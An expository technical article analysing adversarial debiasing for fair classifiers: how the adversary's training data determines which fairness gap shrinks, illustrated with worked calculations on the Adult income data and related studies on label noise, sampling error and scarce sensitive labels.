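Absolute values also turn noise into apparent unfairness. If the true difference is 0, the measured difference will by chance be above 0 in some samples and below it in others. The absolute values will therefore average more than 0, even though the signed values average out to 0. In simulations, *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found that every disparity measure it considered overestimated the true disparity.

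Sampling error is largest for small groups. If the 2017 test set had the same mix as the training file, only about 295 of its 8,140 people were high-earning women. A model that recognised high earners of both genders at the same underlying rate of 63% would still show an Equality Gap of about 0.024 on average by chance, two-fifths of the baseline's 0.0589. The same calculation gives less than 0.01 for the other two gaps. Averaging over ten training runs doesn't remove this error if every run uses the same test set. An Equality Gap of 0.02 for high earners is therefore hard to distinguish from 0.

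### One threshold among many

All three gaps describe a model at a single threshold, and they can change when the threshold does. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, give an example with four people. Two from one group have scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and two from the other have 0.45 and 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, one person in each group gets a positive prediction, so the Parity Gap is 0. With a threshold of 0.6, only the person with 0.65 does, so the gap is 0.5. (The paper prints 0.67, which does not follow from its numbers.) The second group's scores are higher on average, but the Parity Gap at 0.5 does not reflect this difference.

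Organisations change their thresholds, for instance when a college has more applicants or fewer places than the year before. Han and colleagues therefore propose measuring the area between the two groups' cumulative score distributions, which equals the average Parity Gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For the four people, this area is 0.1. It is 0 only when both groups have the same distribution of scores, in which case demographic parity holds at every threshold. Similarly, Hardt and colleagues point out that if the score is independent of the group among people with the same true label, equalized odds holds at every threshold.

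The 2017 paper's rule of matching the overall positive rate at least makes models comparable, because a model can't narrow its gaps just by predicting fewer positives. But two models with equal gaps at the thresholds this rule sets could have very different gaps at other thresholds.

Income data involve a second cut-off, the $50,000 that defines the label. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult data with exact incomes and varied this cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000. An ordinary model's accuracy and the size of its gaps both changed substantially. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000, close to the median income of the time, than with one near $50,000. When they used one common method to enforce demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. Results on Adult therefore partly reflect its creators' somewhat arbitrary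 choice of cut-off.

### When the labels are wrong

The Equality Gaps compare predictions with recorded labels, while the Parity Gap ignores labels. This gives demographic parity an advantage that Hardt and colleagues don't mention in their objections to it. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that if one group's labels contain errors, a model that satisfies demographic parity on the flawed data also satisfies it on the correct data, but a model with equal true positive rates on the flawed data may not have them on the correct data.

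Suppose that 1,000 women earn more than $50,000 and a model correctly identifies 600 of them, the same 60% as for men. The records also list 200 low-earning women as high earners by mistake, and the model predicts that 10 of these are high earners. The measured rate for women is then 610 out of 1,200, or 51%, which produces an Equality Gap of 9 points where none exists. The gap for low earners stays correct if the mistakes are random, because the women still recorded as low earners are a representative sample of all low-earning women. Other errors can hide a real gap. According to *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), a classifier that appears fair on data whose errors favour one group will actually have unequal odds, and fitting the flawed labels more closely makes this worse.

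Outcomes that someone has to detect or judge are more prone to this problem than incomes are. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examined COMPAS, a score that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, allowing for unrecorded reoffending among white defendants. For each error rate it considered, some amount of unrecorded reoffending would have made the rates for white and Black defendants equal. That amount differed between error rates, so no single correction to the labels would have removed all the disparities.

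Even with correct labels and a large sample, there is a limit to what the gaps can detect. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations to show this. In the first, the best score combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with one that merely reveals the person's group, such as the languages spoken at home. In the second, the best score uses only wealth, which directly affects whether people repay a loan but differs between the groups. Only the first looks like profiling, yet the scores, outcomes and groups have the same joint distribution in both, so every gap is identical. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend treating a gap as a reason to investigate how a model reaches its predictions, not as proof that the model is fair or unfair.

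## The argument that the adversary's data selects the definition of fairness

A developer who has chosen one of the three gaps still needs a way to make training reduce that gap and not another. Changing λ does not do this, because λ sets only the strength of the push to hide Z. Beutel and colleagues argue that the developer makes the choice by deciding which examples go into S, the adversary's dataset. Set out as premises, their argument is:

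1. At the optimum, h contains no information about Z on the examples in S.
2. The prediction depends only on h, so on S it contains no information about Z either.
3. If S holds only examples with Y = 1, this is equality of opportunity for that label. If S holds only examples with Y = 0, it is equality of opportunity for the other label.
4. If S holds examples with both labels, this is demographic parity.

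Beutel et al. give the example of a model that predicts whether a piece of content is "dangerous" without depending on its topic. Y = 1 means that the content is *not* dangerous, so an S with only Y = 1 contains only harmless content.

Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts about religion and 2% of harmless posts about cooking. An adversary trained on harmless posts could use the flags to guess the topic, so the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to even out the two rates. The adversary never receives a dangerous post, so the encoder can still represent a slur that occurs only in hateful posts about one religion. Beutel and colleagues mention slurs as a topic-specific feature that the model can keep.

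This freedom has a limit that Beutel et al. don't discuss. The encoder receives X but not Y, so it can treat harmless and dangerous posts differently only to the extent that it can tell them apart from X. If a word appears in both, hiding it in harmless posts also hides it in dangerous ones. An S with only one label can therefore also change the gap for the other label, in a direction that can't be predicted from the argument.

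### From a beaten adversary to a fair prediction

Premise 1 assumes that the encoder removes all the information the adversary could use. At a finite λ, the optimum can instead be a compromise between removing that information and predicting the label, as a calculation from the Adult counts shows. Suppose S has the same mix of people as the training file, and an ideal encoder outputs only the true label. Its label loss is 0, but its output reveals a little about gender because 85% of high earners are men. The best adversary's loss is therefore 0.026 lower than with guessing from the share of men alone.

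If the encoder hid gender completely, the label loss could not fall below about 0.125, because the base rates differ. The encoder that leaks gender therefore has a lower combined objective as long as λ is below about 4.8. With only high earners in S, an encoder that outputs the true label gives the same output for everyone in S, so predicting the label no longer conflicts with hiding gender.

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of the argument for an adversary that receives the prediction instead of h. They list the adversary's complete failure among their assumptions. They also prove that an adversary gains nothing from the prediction if training converges, but only for loss functions with a convenient shape that, as they acknowledge, neural networks mostly lack. (A later section takes up whether an adversary that fails in practice has failed because the information is gone.)

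Premise 2 holds if h is independent of Z on S, because nothing computed from h alone can then depend on Z. But Beutel and colleagues write that h would be "uncorrelated" with Z, which is a weaker condition. Suppose h is a single number that equals 0 for every woman, +1 for half the men and −1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both genders, so h and gender are uncorrelated. But a prediction head that predicts positive whenever h exceeds 0.5 selects half the men and none of the women, so the Parity Gap is 0.5.

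A simple adversary such as logistic regression can miss this. It multiplies h by a single weight, and the effects of the men at +1 and the men at −1 on that weight cancel out. If the groups are equal in size, the best weight is 0 and the loss is 0.693, the same as for guessing. The adversary fails even though a prediction head of the same form treats the two genders very differently. An adversary with its own hidden layer could respond to the size of h regardless of its sign, and would identify everyone correctly.

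Zhang and colleagues make the same point in general terms, noting that beating a linear adversary guarantees only that no linear relationship remains. This probably applies to the 2017 experiment. Its model had a single hidden layer shared by both heads, which suggests that the adversary was linear in h.

### One label in S

Given full independence, premise 3 holds by definition, whatever the base rates or the number of men and women in S.

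Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove a general version. They consider applying a model to a new population whose base rates differ, but in which people with a given label and group have the same distribution of inputs as before. The model's true and false positive rates in each group stay the same, so if it satisfies equality of opportunity or equalized odds in the first population, it also does in the second. S and the whole population can be the two populations.

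This requires the examples in S to be typical of their own label and group. Suppose S consists of users who volunteered their gender, and the high-earning women among them have more conventional careers than other high-earning women. A model could then recognise high-earning men and women at equal rates in S but miss a larger share of high-earning women than men outside it. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) studies a related problem, in which a past policy determined whose outcomes were observed. For instance, a lender learns whether people repay only if it gave them a loan. Equality of opportunity among past borrowers is then a different condition from equality of opportunity among all applicants.

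Others have adopted the technique. For equality of opportunity, Zhang and colleagues train the adversary only on examples with one label and refer readers to the 2017 paper for details. For the same goal, *Fairness GAN* (2018), a method for generating less biased artificial data, applies its fairness loss only to generated examples with a positive outcome.

### Both labels in S

Premise 4 moves from a fact about S to a claim about the population, and the two can differ. Rivas and Frank's identity shows why, with TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

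rate of positive predictions = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

Here q is the share of the group that has Y = 1. In the population q is the base rate, but in S the developer sets q by choosing the examples. Premise 4 is guaranteed only when q in S matches the base rate for each group, men and women.

The ratio of men to women in S does not matter, because the formula applies to each group separately. A developer can sample equal numbers of men and women and still aim for demographic parity, as long as each gender keeps its natural mix of incomes. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) take this approach in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. Their objective for demographic parity averages the adversary's error within each group, so both groups count equally, and leaves each group's mix of labels unchanged.

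For the variant with both labels, Beutel and colleagues trained the adversary on equal numbers of high and low earners, and in its balanced version on equal numbers of men and women as well. If the adversary's data S contained the four combinations of gender and income in equal numbers, then q, the share of high earners within each gender, was 0.5 for both men and women. Making the prediction independent of gender on such an S only requires TPR + FPR to be the same for men and women, so TPR and FPR can still each differ between them.

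Three hypothetical classifiers, which are not from the 2017 paper, show that this condition is weak. Their figures follow from the formula and the Adult base rates of 30.6% for men and 10.9% for women. In each classifier, h is a single number, 0 or 1, which the prediction head copies. Both h and the prediction are exactly independent of gender on the balanced S.

| | Perfect classifier | Same rates for both genders | Different rates, equal sums |
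|---|---|---|---|
| Men: TPR and FPR | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.1 |
| Women: TPR and FPR | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| Positive rate on balanced S, each gender | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| Positive rate in the population, men | 0.306 | 0.253 | 0.283 |
| Positive rate in the population, women | 0.109 | 0.155 | 0.244 |
| Parity Gap (before rounding) | 0.196 | 0.098 | 0.040 |
| Equality Gap, high earners | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
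| Equality Gap, low earners | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

A perfect classifier has a Parity Gap of 0.196, but the adversary can do no better than chance against it. When both genders have a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.1, the Parity Gap is half as large, at 0.098. When men have a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1, and women have a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.2, the model violates demographic parity and both forms of equality of opportunity, but the adversary still can't beat chance. The condition even allows a classifier that is always right about men and flips a coin for women, because TPR and FPR add up to 1 for both genders.

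In the formula above, the rate of positive predictions rises with the base rate, with a slope of TPR − FPR. Asiaee and Aryan prove a general form of the mismatch, which is that a classifier that beats chance in both groups cannot satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of base rates unless the changes in the groups' base rates are inversely proportional to their slopes. From the balanced S to the Adult population, the base rate falls by 0.194 for men and 0.391 for women. Demographic parity could hold in both only if TPR − FPR, which measures how well the model tells high earners from low earners, were about half as large for women as for men.

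Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, prove a limit on how much the violation of demographic parity can grow when base rates change. With two groups, the limit is the change in each group's base rate times its slope, summed over the groups. For the classifier with the same rates for both genders, this gives 0.29, about three times the actual 0.098. Chen, Raab and colleagues note that their bound is loose when both groups' rates of positive predictions move in the same direction, as happens here. Base rates also change over time, so an S that matches the population today may not match it in a few years.

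Classifiers trained without an adversary can also have nearly equal sums but unequal rates. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, weighted the training examples so that positive and negative labels counted equally within each group. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, this makes the sum of the average scores for the two labels the same in every group, but noted that it doesn't guarantee equalized odds. In one of their datasets, a model predicted which bank customers would open a term deposit, with the customers split into two groups at age 25. On the training data, the sums of TPR and FPR were nearly identical for the two groups, but the TPRs differed by about 7 percentage points.

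Beutel and colleagues do not say whether they balanced gender within each income level or only overall. The difference matters because gender can still be correlated with income when it is balanced only overall. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) used a set of tweets split equally between happy and sad, and between African American English and Standard American English. But 80% of the African American English tweets were happy, compared with 20% of the Standard American English ones. On data like these, even a perfect classifier's predictions reveal information about the dialect. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) similarly argues that giving groups equal weight in the main training data does not produce equality of opportunity, because it does not remove the link between group and label.

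### Showing the adversary the true label

To aim for equalized odds, a developer can give the adversary the true label along with h. The encoder then has to remove any information about gender in h beyond what the label provides.

An adversary that doesn't see the label is right half the time on the balanced S against the classifier with unequal rates but equal sums. An adversary that sees the label can guess "man" when a high earner gets a positive prediction and "woman" when a high earner gets a negative one, and do the reverse for low earners. This makes it right 55% of the time, which gives the encoder a gradient to follow. When the adversary sees the label, the mix of labels in S also no longer affects which definition the optimum satisfies, as long as S has enough typical examples of each combination of sex and label.

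An adversary that sees the label also needs a different benchmark for its loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that equalized odds holds when the adversary can do no better with the prediction and the label than with the label alone. With the Adult data's natural mix, guessing sex from the overall share of men gives a loss of 0.635, while guessing it from the label gives 0.609. A developer who judged the label-aware adversary against 0.635 would wrongly conclude that the model was still leaking information about sex.

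The way the adversary receives the label also matters. If a developer appends Y to h and uses a linear adversary, the adversary applies the same weight to h for high and low earners. In the example with equal sums, a positive prediction makes "man" more likely among high earners and "woman" more likely among low earners. These effects cancel, so the best weight is still 0 and the adversary still learns nothing. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by also giving their adversary the prediction multiplied by y and by 1 − y, so that it could weight the prediction differently for each label.

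Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, instead trained two adversaries, one on the examples with each label. They prove that if h has the same distribution for both groups within each label, every classifier built on h satisfies equalized odds and has a Parity Gap no larger than the difference in base rates. This bound follows from the formula for positive predictions, which makes the Parity Gap equal to (TPR − FPR) times that difference when both groups have the same TPR and FPR. On the Adult data, their method reduced the equalized-odds gap to a small value, while Edwards and Storkey's method, which aims at demographic parity, reduced the Parity Gap the most.

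Han, Baldwin and Cohn compared several ways of using the label. They tested them on the tweets and on online biographies, where the model predicted a person's profession and the sensitive attributes were gender and economic status. Their own design puts two kinds of layer in front of a single adversary: one shared by all labels and one specific to each label. The fairness score below would be 100 if true positive rates were equal across groups for every label. For each method, they picked the fairest model that lost no more than 5% of accuracy on separate validation data, and they averaged the results of five runs.

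| Adversary | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| Without the label | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| Label appended to h | 67.9 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
| One adversary per label | 68.3 | 95.3 | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Shared and label-specific layers | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |

Han, Baldwin and Cohn found that appending the label made little difference, although their adversary was nonlinear and could in principle have learned to use it. Both designs with separate parts for each label improved fairness by 2 to 4 points over the adversary without the label. The researchers prefer their own design, but the difference between the two was about as large as the variation between runs. Extra capacity doesn't seem to explain the gains, since a larger adversary without the label scored only 92.0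 on the tweets and 62.1 on the biographies.

The four premises do not predict the largest improvement in the table. On the tweets, an adversary without the label raised the score for equal true positive rates from 61 to 93. If h had become independent of dialect on the training data, equal rates would have been possible only for a useless classifier. A model that is right 68% of the time for each label and dialect gives positive predictions to 61% of the tweets in one dialect and 39% in the other, so its predictions depend on dialect. Training must therefore have stopped well short of the optimum in premise 1, after the gaps in true positive rates had narrowed.

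Giving the adversary the label does not guarantee equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues did this and found that their models often ended up closer to demographic parity. Gradually raising the adversarial weight during training helped.

On some datasets, the choice of data for the adversary makes little difference. Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. They trained one adversary with the true label and another without it, and used the second for their main results. It cut the difference between Black and white defendants from 0.21 to 0.02 for high-risk predictions, from 0.27 to 0.02 for false negatives and from 0.15 to 0.01 for false positives, while accuracy stayed at 70%. In Zhao and colleagues' version of the Broward data, the two groups' base rates differ by 0.129.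 A model with 70% accuracy has a TPR − FPR of roughly 0.4, so if it satisfied equalized odds exactly, its Parity Gap would be about 0.05. A perfect classifier on the Adult data would have a Parity Gap of 0.196, so Adult is a better test of whether the adversary's data selects the definition of fairness.

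## The experiment on income data

Beutel and colleagues tested their argument on the Adult records, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The encoder was a single hidden layer of 128 units, each of which output a weighted sum of the inputs, or 0 if that sum was negative. The prediction head and the adversary took these 128 numbers as input.

Beutel et al. trained each model for 100,000 steps with a step size of 0.01, using Adagrad, an optimiser that shrinks a parameter's steps as its past gradients add up. Adagrad probably suits adversarial training fairly well, because smaller steps slow the outward spiral that simultaneous updates can cause and the standard version has no momentum.

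Each step used 32 examples for the prediction head and another 32 for the adversary, drawn from separate streams so that the researchers could change S without changing the data for the main task. Each stream supplied 3.2 million examples over training. That is about 98 passes through the 32,561 training records, but 1,600 passes through an S of 2,000 examples.

Three properties of S varied:

- **Gender:** either the same mix as the training data ("unbalanced") or equal numbers of men and women ("balanced").
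- **Income:** only low earners, only high earners, or equal numbers of both.
- **Size:** 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 examples, with 2,000 as the default.

Beutel et al. also varied λ for each version. They averaged the results of ten training runs and tested on 8,140 people. The paper plots the results as curves, and its text gives exact scores only for the baseline model without an adversary, so the findings below describe the direction of each effect more than its size.

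### Equal numbers of men and women

All the fairness measures improved much more when S was balanced by gender than when it was unbalanced, and the results varied less across the ten runs, but accuracy also fell further.

One likely reason is that an adversary can always ignore h and guess from the share of men in S. Only 15% of the high earners in the Adult data are women, so an adversary that gives everyone an 85% probability of being a man has a loss of 0.42. On balanced data, the best such guess has a loss of 0.69. The encoder can't keep the adversary's loss above that of the best such guess for long, so it has less to gain from hiding gender when S is unbalanced.

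Imbalance also weakens the gradient. An adversary that has learned only the share of men predicts 0.85 for everyone, so it is off by 0.15 for each man and 0.85 for each woman, an average of 0.26 over S. On balanced data the average is 0.5. The gradient at h is the adversary's error times its weight, so for the same weight the encoder receives a gradient about half as large as it would on balanced data.

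| Examples in S | Women | Loss from guessing | Push, relative to balanced S | Women in an S of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners, natural mix | 15% | 0.42 | 0.51 | 301 |
| Low earners, natural mix | 39% | 0.67 | 0.95 | 776 |
| Any income, overall mix | 33% | 0.63 | 0.89 | 662 |
| Balanced | 50% | 0.69 | 1 | 1,000 |

It is unclear which row describes the unbalanced S with only high earners. Beutel and colleagues define "unbalanced" as matching the gender mix of the overall training data, which would make even this S 33% women. But their conclusion compares balanced data with "a random sample", and a random sample of high earners would be 15% women. If the 33% figure is right, the push was only 11% weaker than on balanced data. That difference seems too small to explain a much stronger effect.

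Even if the negated gradient was half as strong, doubling λ would roughly make up for it. Raising λ also tends to improve fairness and lower accuracy, the same pattern the balanced models showed. Beutel and colleagues don't describe a comparison that would show whether balance gives more fairness at the same accuracy or simply acts like a larger λ.

A larger λ can't reduce noise, however. A random batch of 32 high earners contains about five women, give or take two, who account for half of the adversary's total error. A balanced batch contains about 16 women, give or take three, which probably explains why the balanced runs were steadier.

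### When cross-entropy misleads the adversary

Madras and colleagues constructed an example in which imbalance hides a large difference between groups. Of every 100 people, 95 belong to one group and 5 to the other. The representation h is a single number. It equals 1 for 3 people in the larger group and 2 people in the smaller one, and 0 for everyone else. A prediction head that copies h would give positive predictions to about 3% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one, a Parity Gap of 0.368.

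An adversary trained with cross-entropy learns the correct probabilities. Someone with h = 0 belongs to the smaller group with probability 3/95, or about 0.03, and someone with h = 1 with probability 2/5, or 0.4. Both are below 0.5, so if the adversary must choose one group for each person, it assigns everyone to the larger group and detects no difference between the groups. An adversary trained to maximise the difference would predict the smaller group whenever h = 1 and detect the full difference of 0.368. This is why Madras and colleagues average the adversary's absolute error within each group instead of using cross-entropy.

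The example somewhat overstates the problem for gradient negation, which uses the adversary's probabilities rather than its yes-or-no answers. Knowing h lowers the adversary's loss from 0.199 to 0.167, so the encoder still gets a weak signal. With equal numbers from each group, the same h would lower the loss more than three times as much, from 0.693 to 0.578. The adversary's probabilities would then be 0.38 and 0.93, on opposite sides of 0.5, so its yes-or-no answers would also depend on h. Balanced sampling solves the problem in this example without a new loss function.

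Experiments on Adult give some support to this view. Madras and colleagues got a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity with their loss than with Edwards and Storkey's cross-entropy, particularly when the gap was small. But their loss both balanced the groups and replaced cross-entropy, so this comparison doesn't show which change helped. Zhao and colleagues balanced the groups but kept cross-entropy, and they reduced the equalized-odds gap on Adult more than Madras and colleagues did. That suggests balance matters more than the type of loss, although Zhao and colleagues also used two adversaries instead of one, which they think contributed.

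The evidence from text is less encouraging. Han and colleagues ran tests on tweets and biographies, weighting the adversary's training examples so that each demographic group counted equally within each label. This did not improve the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. On the tweets, the fairness score fell from 95.2 to 90.4 while accuracy rose by one point, and on the biographies both barely changed. The fairness scores with weighting varied by about five points between runs. Han and colleagues suggest that the main model also learns mostly from the majority group within each label, so an adversary trained on the same imbalance can already identify the groups well enough.

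There may be a simpler explanation. Han and colleagues applied the weights only when training the adversary and left the reversed gradient to the encoder unweighted. A balanced S changes both the adversary's training and that gradient, so their experiment tested only part of what Beutel and colleagues did.

### Which incomes S contains

The choice of income labels in S had the effect the theory predicts. An S of high earners did the most to reduce the Equality Gap for high earners, and an S of low earners did the most for low earners. An S with both groups improved all three measures.

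Madras and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Adult dataset with a different design. They trained encoders with a separate adversarial objective for each of three fairness definitions: demographic parity, equalized odds and equality of opportunity. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its output without a fairness constraint. Each objective tended to give the best trade-off on its own definition, most clearly when the gaps were small. Elsewhere the improvements were uneven, which they attributed to unstable training.

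The result when S contains both labels fits the theory less well. A model that gave 24.1% of each gender a positive prediction would reach exact demographic parity. If it also recognised 60% of high earners of each gender, it would mistake about 8% of low-earning men and about 20% of low-earning women for high earners. The Equality Gap for low earners would then be 0.114, slightly larger than the baseline's 0.1076 but in the opposite direction.

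A model that improves on all three measures has therefore probably not reached demographic parity. The reconstructed baseline gave men more positive predictions than women at both income levels, so shifting some positive predictions from men to women narrows every gap at first. As the shift continues, the gap for low earners starts to widen again.

### How much data the adversary needed

Beutel and colleagues say that in most cases an S of only 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect, but they don't report a statistical test. Their curves for different sizes of S cover only a balanced S of low earners, which they describe as one of the more conservative cases.

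The Adult data has too few high-earning women to run the same comparison for high earners. A balanced S of 4,000 high earners needs 2,000 different women, but the training file has only 1,179. Even the default size of 2,000 uses 1,000 of them, or 85%.

Counting only the examples in S also understates the work of finding them. Suppose a company knows everyone's income but has to pay to find out each person's gender. To find 250 women for a balanced S of 500, it would have to check about 640 low earners or about 1,660 high earners. For a balanced S of 2,000 high earners, it would have to check about 6,650 people, most of the high earners in the training file. Balance may well be worth this cost, but the company would need gender labels for more than 1.5% of the examples.

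### How precisely the test set measured the gaps

A gap measured on a test set is an estimate, and its standard error is the typical distance between such estimates and the value in the whole population. If r is the share of high earners whom the model recognises and n is the number of them in the test set, the standard error of the difference between men (m) and women (w) is:

√( r_m(1 − r_m)/n_m + r_w(1 − r_w)/n_w )

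The test set has about 1,665 high-earning men and 295 high-earning women. With the reconstructed baseline rates, these counts give the baseline's gap of 0.0589 a standard error of 0.031, mostly because there are so few women. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.002 to 0.120. It barely includes zero, so the baseline might recognise high earners of both genders equally well.

Averaging over training runs can't shrink this error, but testing on all 16,281 Adult records outside the training file, instead of half of them (8,140), would have cut the standard error to about 0.022.

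Comparisons between two models on the same test set are more precise, because much of the sampling error affects both models equally. If adding an adversary changes the prediction for one in ten high earners of each gender, the standard error of the change in the gap is at most about 0.02. The experiment can therefore show that high-income data reduced the gap considerably, but not that the remaining gap is 0.

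In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) derived a general method for calculating such errors and tested it with 20 random splits of Adult and of the COMPAS data on American defendants. A common rule is to call a model unfair if the difference in positive predictions exceeds 0.1. For one small group in COMPAS, the model counted as unfair under this rule in about half of the splits, while their test, which accounts for group size, gave the same result in every split. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) argues that the choice between fixing a gap, monitoring it, collecting more data and doing nothing depends on the context in which people use the model as well as on the error. For the 2017 gap among high earners, collecting more data would be the obvious choice.

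Gaps can also depend on which people are in the training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models at a time on random resamples of the same training set. On COMPAS, the models' predictions were split almost evenly for nearly a quarter of the defendants. When the researchers combined the models and made no prediction where the results conflicted too much, the disparities almost disappeared on most benchmarks. Adult split by sex was one of only two exceptions, which is good evidence that ordinary models treat men and women differently on these data.

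Beutel and colleagues' experiment shows that predictions became fairer by their measures. It does not show that the encoder removed the information about gender, because they did not train a probe, a new classifier trained to predict gender from the finished representation.

### Whether the Adult data are a good test

The task in the Adult dataset is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994, which nobody uses to make decisions about people. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker prepared the records as a general machine learning benchmark. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) criticise the field's reliance on Adult and a few other datasets, whose known faults include contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and coding mistakes.

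The $50,000 cut-off matters in this experiment because few women in the data earned more than that. This affects both the case for balancing S and how precisely the gap can be measured. As the cut-off falls towards zero, women's share of those above it approaches 33%, their share of all the records. Balancing would then change the composition of S much less, and the test set would contain more women with a positive label.

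Ding and colleagues had the same problem in their experiments. High cut-offs left so few positive labels that they found it hard to compare methods for achieving equality of opportunity. *FETA* (2022), a paper on training fairer neural networks, used a cut-off of $30,000 instead because, on its reading, their results show the most severe unfairness near that level.

A different population can also change the results. Ding and colleagues built a replacement for Adult with about 1.66 million records from a 2018 survey. They applied three debiasing methods, none of them adversarial, to each American state separately. One method reduced the violation of demographic parity by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. The larger dataset makes estimates more precise but does not shrink the gaps between groups. An ordinary model's true positive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher for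 white people than for Black people on the rebuilt 1994 data, and 14.8 points higher on the 2018 data.

Simson and colleagues tested seven debiasing methods, including Zhang and colleagues' version of adversarial training, on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. The adversarial method tended to rank well, but its rank varied considerably across combinations, and it often lost a lot of predictive performance in exchange for fairness. They also looked for properties of the data that predicted the size of the equalized-odds gap after debiasing. For most methods, one important predictor was how easily the sensitive attribute could be inferred from the other features. For the adversarial method, this mattered less than structural properties such as the share of columns with yes-or-no values or whole numbers.

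## Training when few sensitive labels exist

The 2017 finding that 500 labelled examples can be enough came from one set of census records and a very small network. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, tested the idea on text. They trained the prediction head on one dataset and the adversary on another, which could overlap with the first or be entirely separate. They present this separation as new. Beutel and colleagues had already given each head its own stream of examples, but drew both streams from the same records.

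### Hiding most of the labels

In the first test, a model predicted whether each of 100,000 tweets was happy or sad, and the sensitive attribute was dialect. Han and his co-authors deleted the dialect label from a random share of the training tweets and trained models with a range of λ values. With labels for 50% or 10% of the tweets, the trade-off between accuracy and the gap in true positive rates was hard to distinguish from that with all the labels. With 1%, or 1,000 tweets, the adversary still narrowed the gap, but accuracy was lower for the same gap.

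The second test used about 31,000 tweets, some of them hate speech, and the sensitive attribute was whether the author was older or younger than the median age. Even 0.1% of the sensitive labels, covering about 31 tweets, gave a trade-off close to the full set's. This result is hard to trust because an adversary with more than 30 or so inputs can usually fit 31 labels perfectly, even wrong ones, so its gradient may carry little information about age in general.

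The choice of λ could also explain the effect. Han and colleagues removed labels only from the training data. They tuned λ on separate development data, which had age labels for about 6,700 tweets. If an adversary does little more than disturb the encoder, some values of λ will still give a smaller gap by luck, and researchers can find them with a large labelled development set. Training with the same 31 labels shuffled would show how much of the effect came from the labels. A company that copied this procedure would still need thousands of sensitive labels to tune λ.

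They also trained adversaries on sensitive labels from other datasets. To make the happy-or-sad model fairer between dialects, they trained its adversary on the hate-speech tweets, which had race labels ("white" or "other"). The trade-off between accuracy and fairness was worse than with 1% of the model's own labels, though some models halved the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. A third model labelled words with their parts of speech, and its adversary trained on 156,500 product reviews by writers of known age. Even in the fairest models of each kind, the difference in accuracy between older and younger writers fell only from 1.74 percentage points to between 1.57 and 1.70, which means very little on a test set of 600 sentences.

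Borrowed data also usually lack the target label Y, a further drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. Without Y, the developer can't restrict S to examples with one label or give the adversary the label as an input. By the argument about data selection, the developer can then aim only for demographic parity, and only for the other dataset's mix of labels.

### When a small labelled set made things worse

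Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), however, found in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* that fairness training on a small labelled subset can produce a less fair model than ordinary training on all the data.

Their main test used about 20,000 photographs of faces. The model predicted which of three age bands a person belonged to, and the sensitive attribute was ethnicity, with four groups. Their measure extends the Equality Gap: it is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of correct predictions, for the age band where that difference is worst. They tried three fairness methods without an adversary. Two of them, MFD and FairHSIC, penalise differences between groups in the hidden representation, and the third, LBC, reweights the training examples. Ordinary training gave a gap of 39.0 percentage points. With ethnicity labels for only 10% of the photographs,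 the gaps were:

| Treatment of the other 90% | MFD | FairHSIC | LBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the photographs | 36.0 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Give them random ethnicity labels | 37.3 | 36.5 | 40.8 |
| Guess their ethnicity with a classifier | 35.8 | 33.5 | 36.5 |
| Guess, but use random labels when unsure | 27.3 | 32.5 | 34.0 |

The pessimistic conclusion comes from the first row, which doesn't describe the 2017 method. Discarding photographs without ethnicity labels also discards their age labels, leaving the model with a tenth of the data for its main task. The 2017 method trains the prediction head on every example.

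The second row is closer. Jung and colleagues prove that giving people random labels, drawn to match each age band's mix of groups, has the same effect on the measured gap as leaving those people out of it. But during training, random labels also weaken the signal from the real ones. Suppose two groups are equal in size and h reveals everyone's group. An adversary with its own small, correctly labelled S can reduce its loss from 0.693 to 0. If 90% of its labels are random, it can do no better than give each person's true group a probability of 0.55, which reduces its loss only to 0.688. A larger λ amplifies both the remaining signal and the noise. Keeping S separate avoids this problem.

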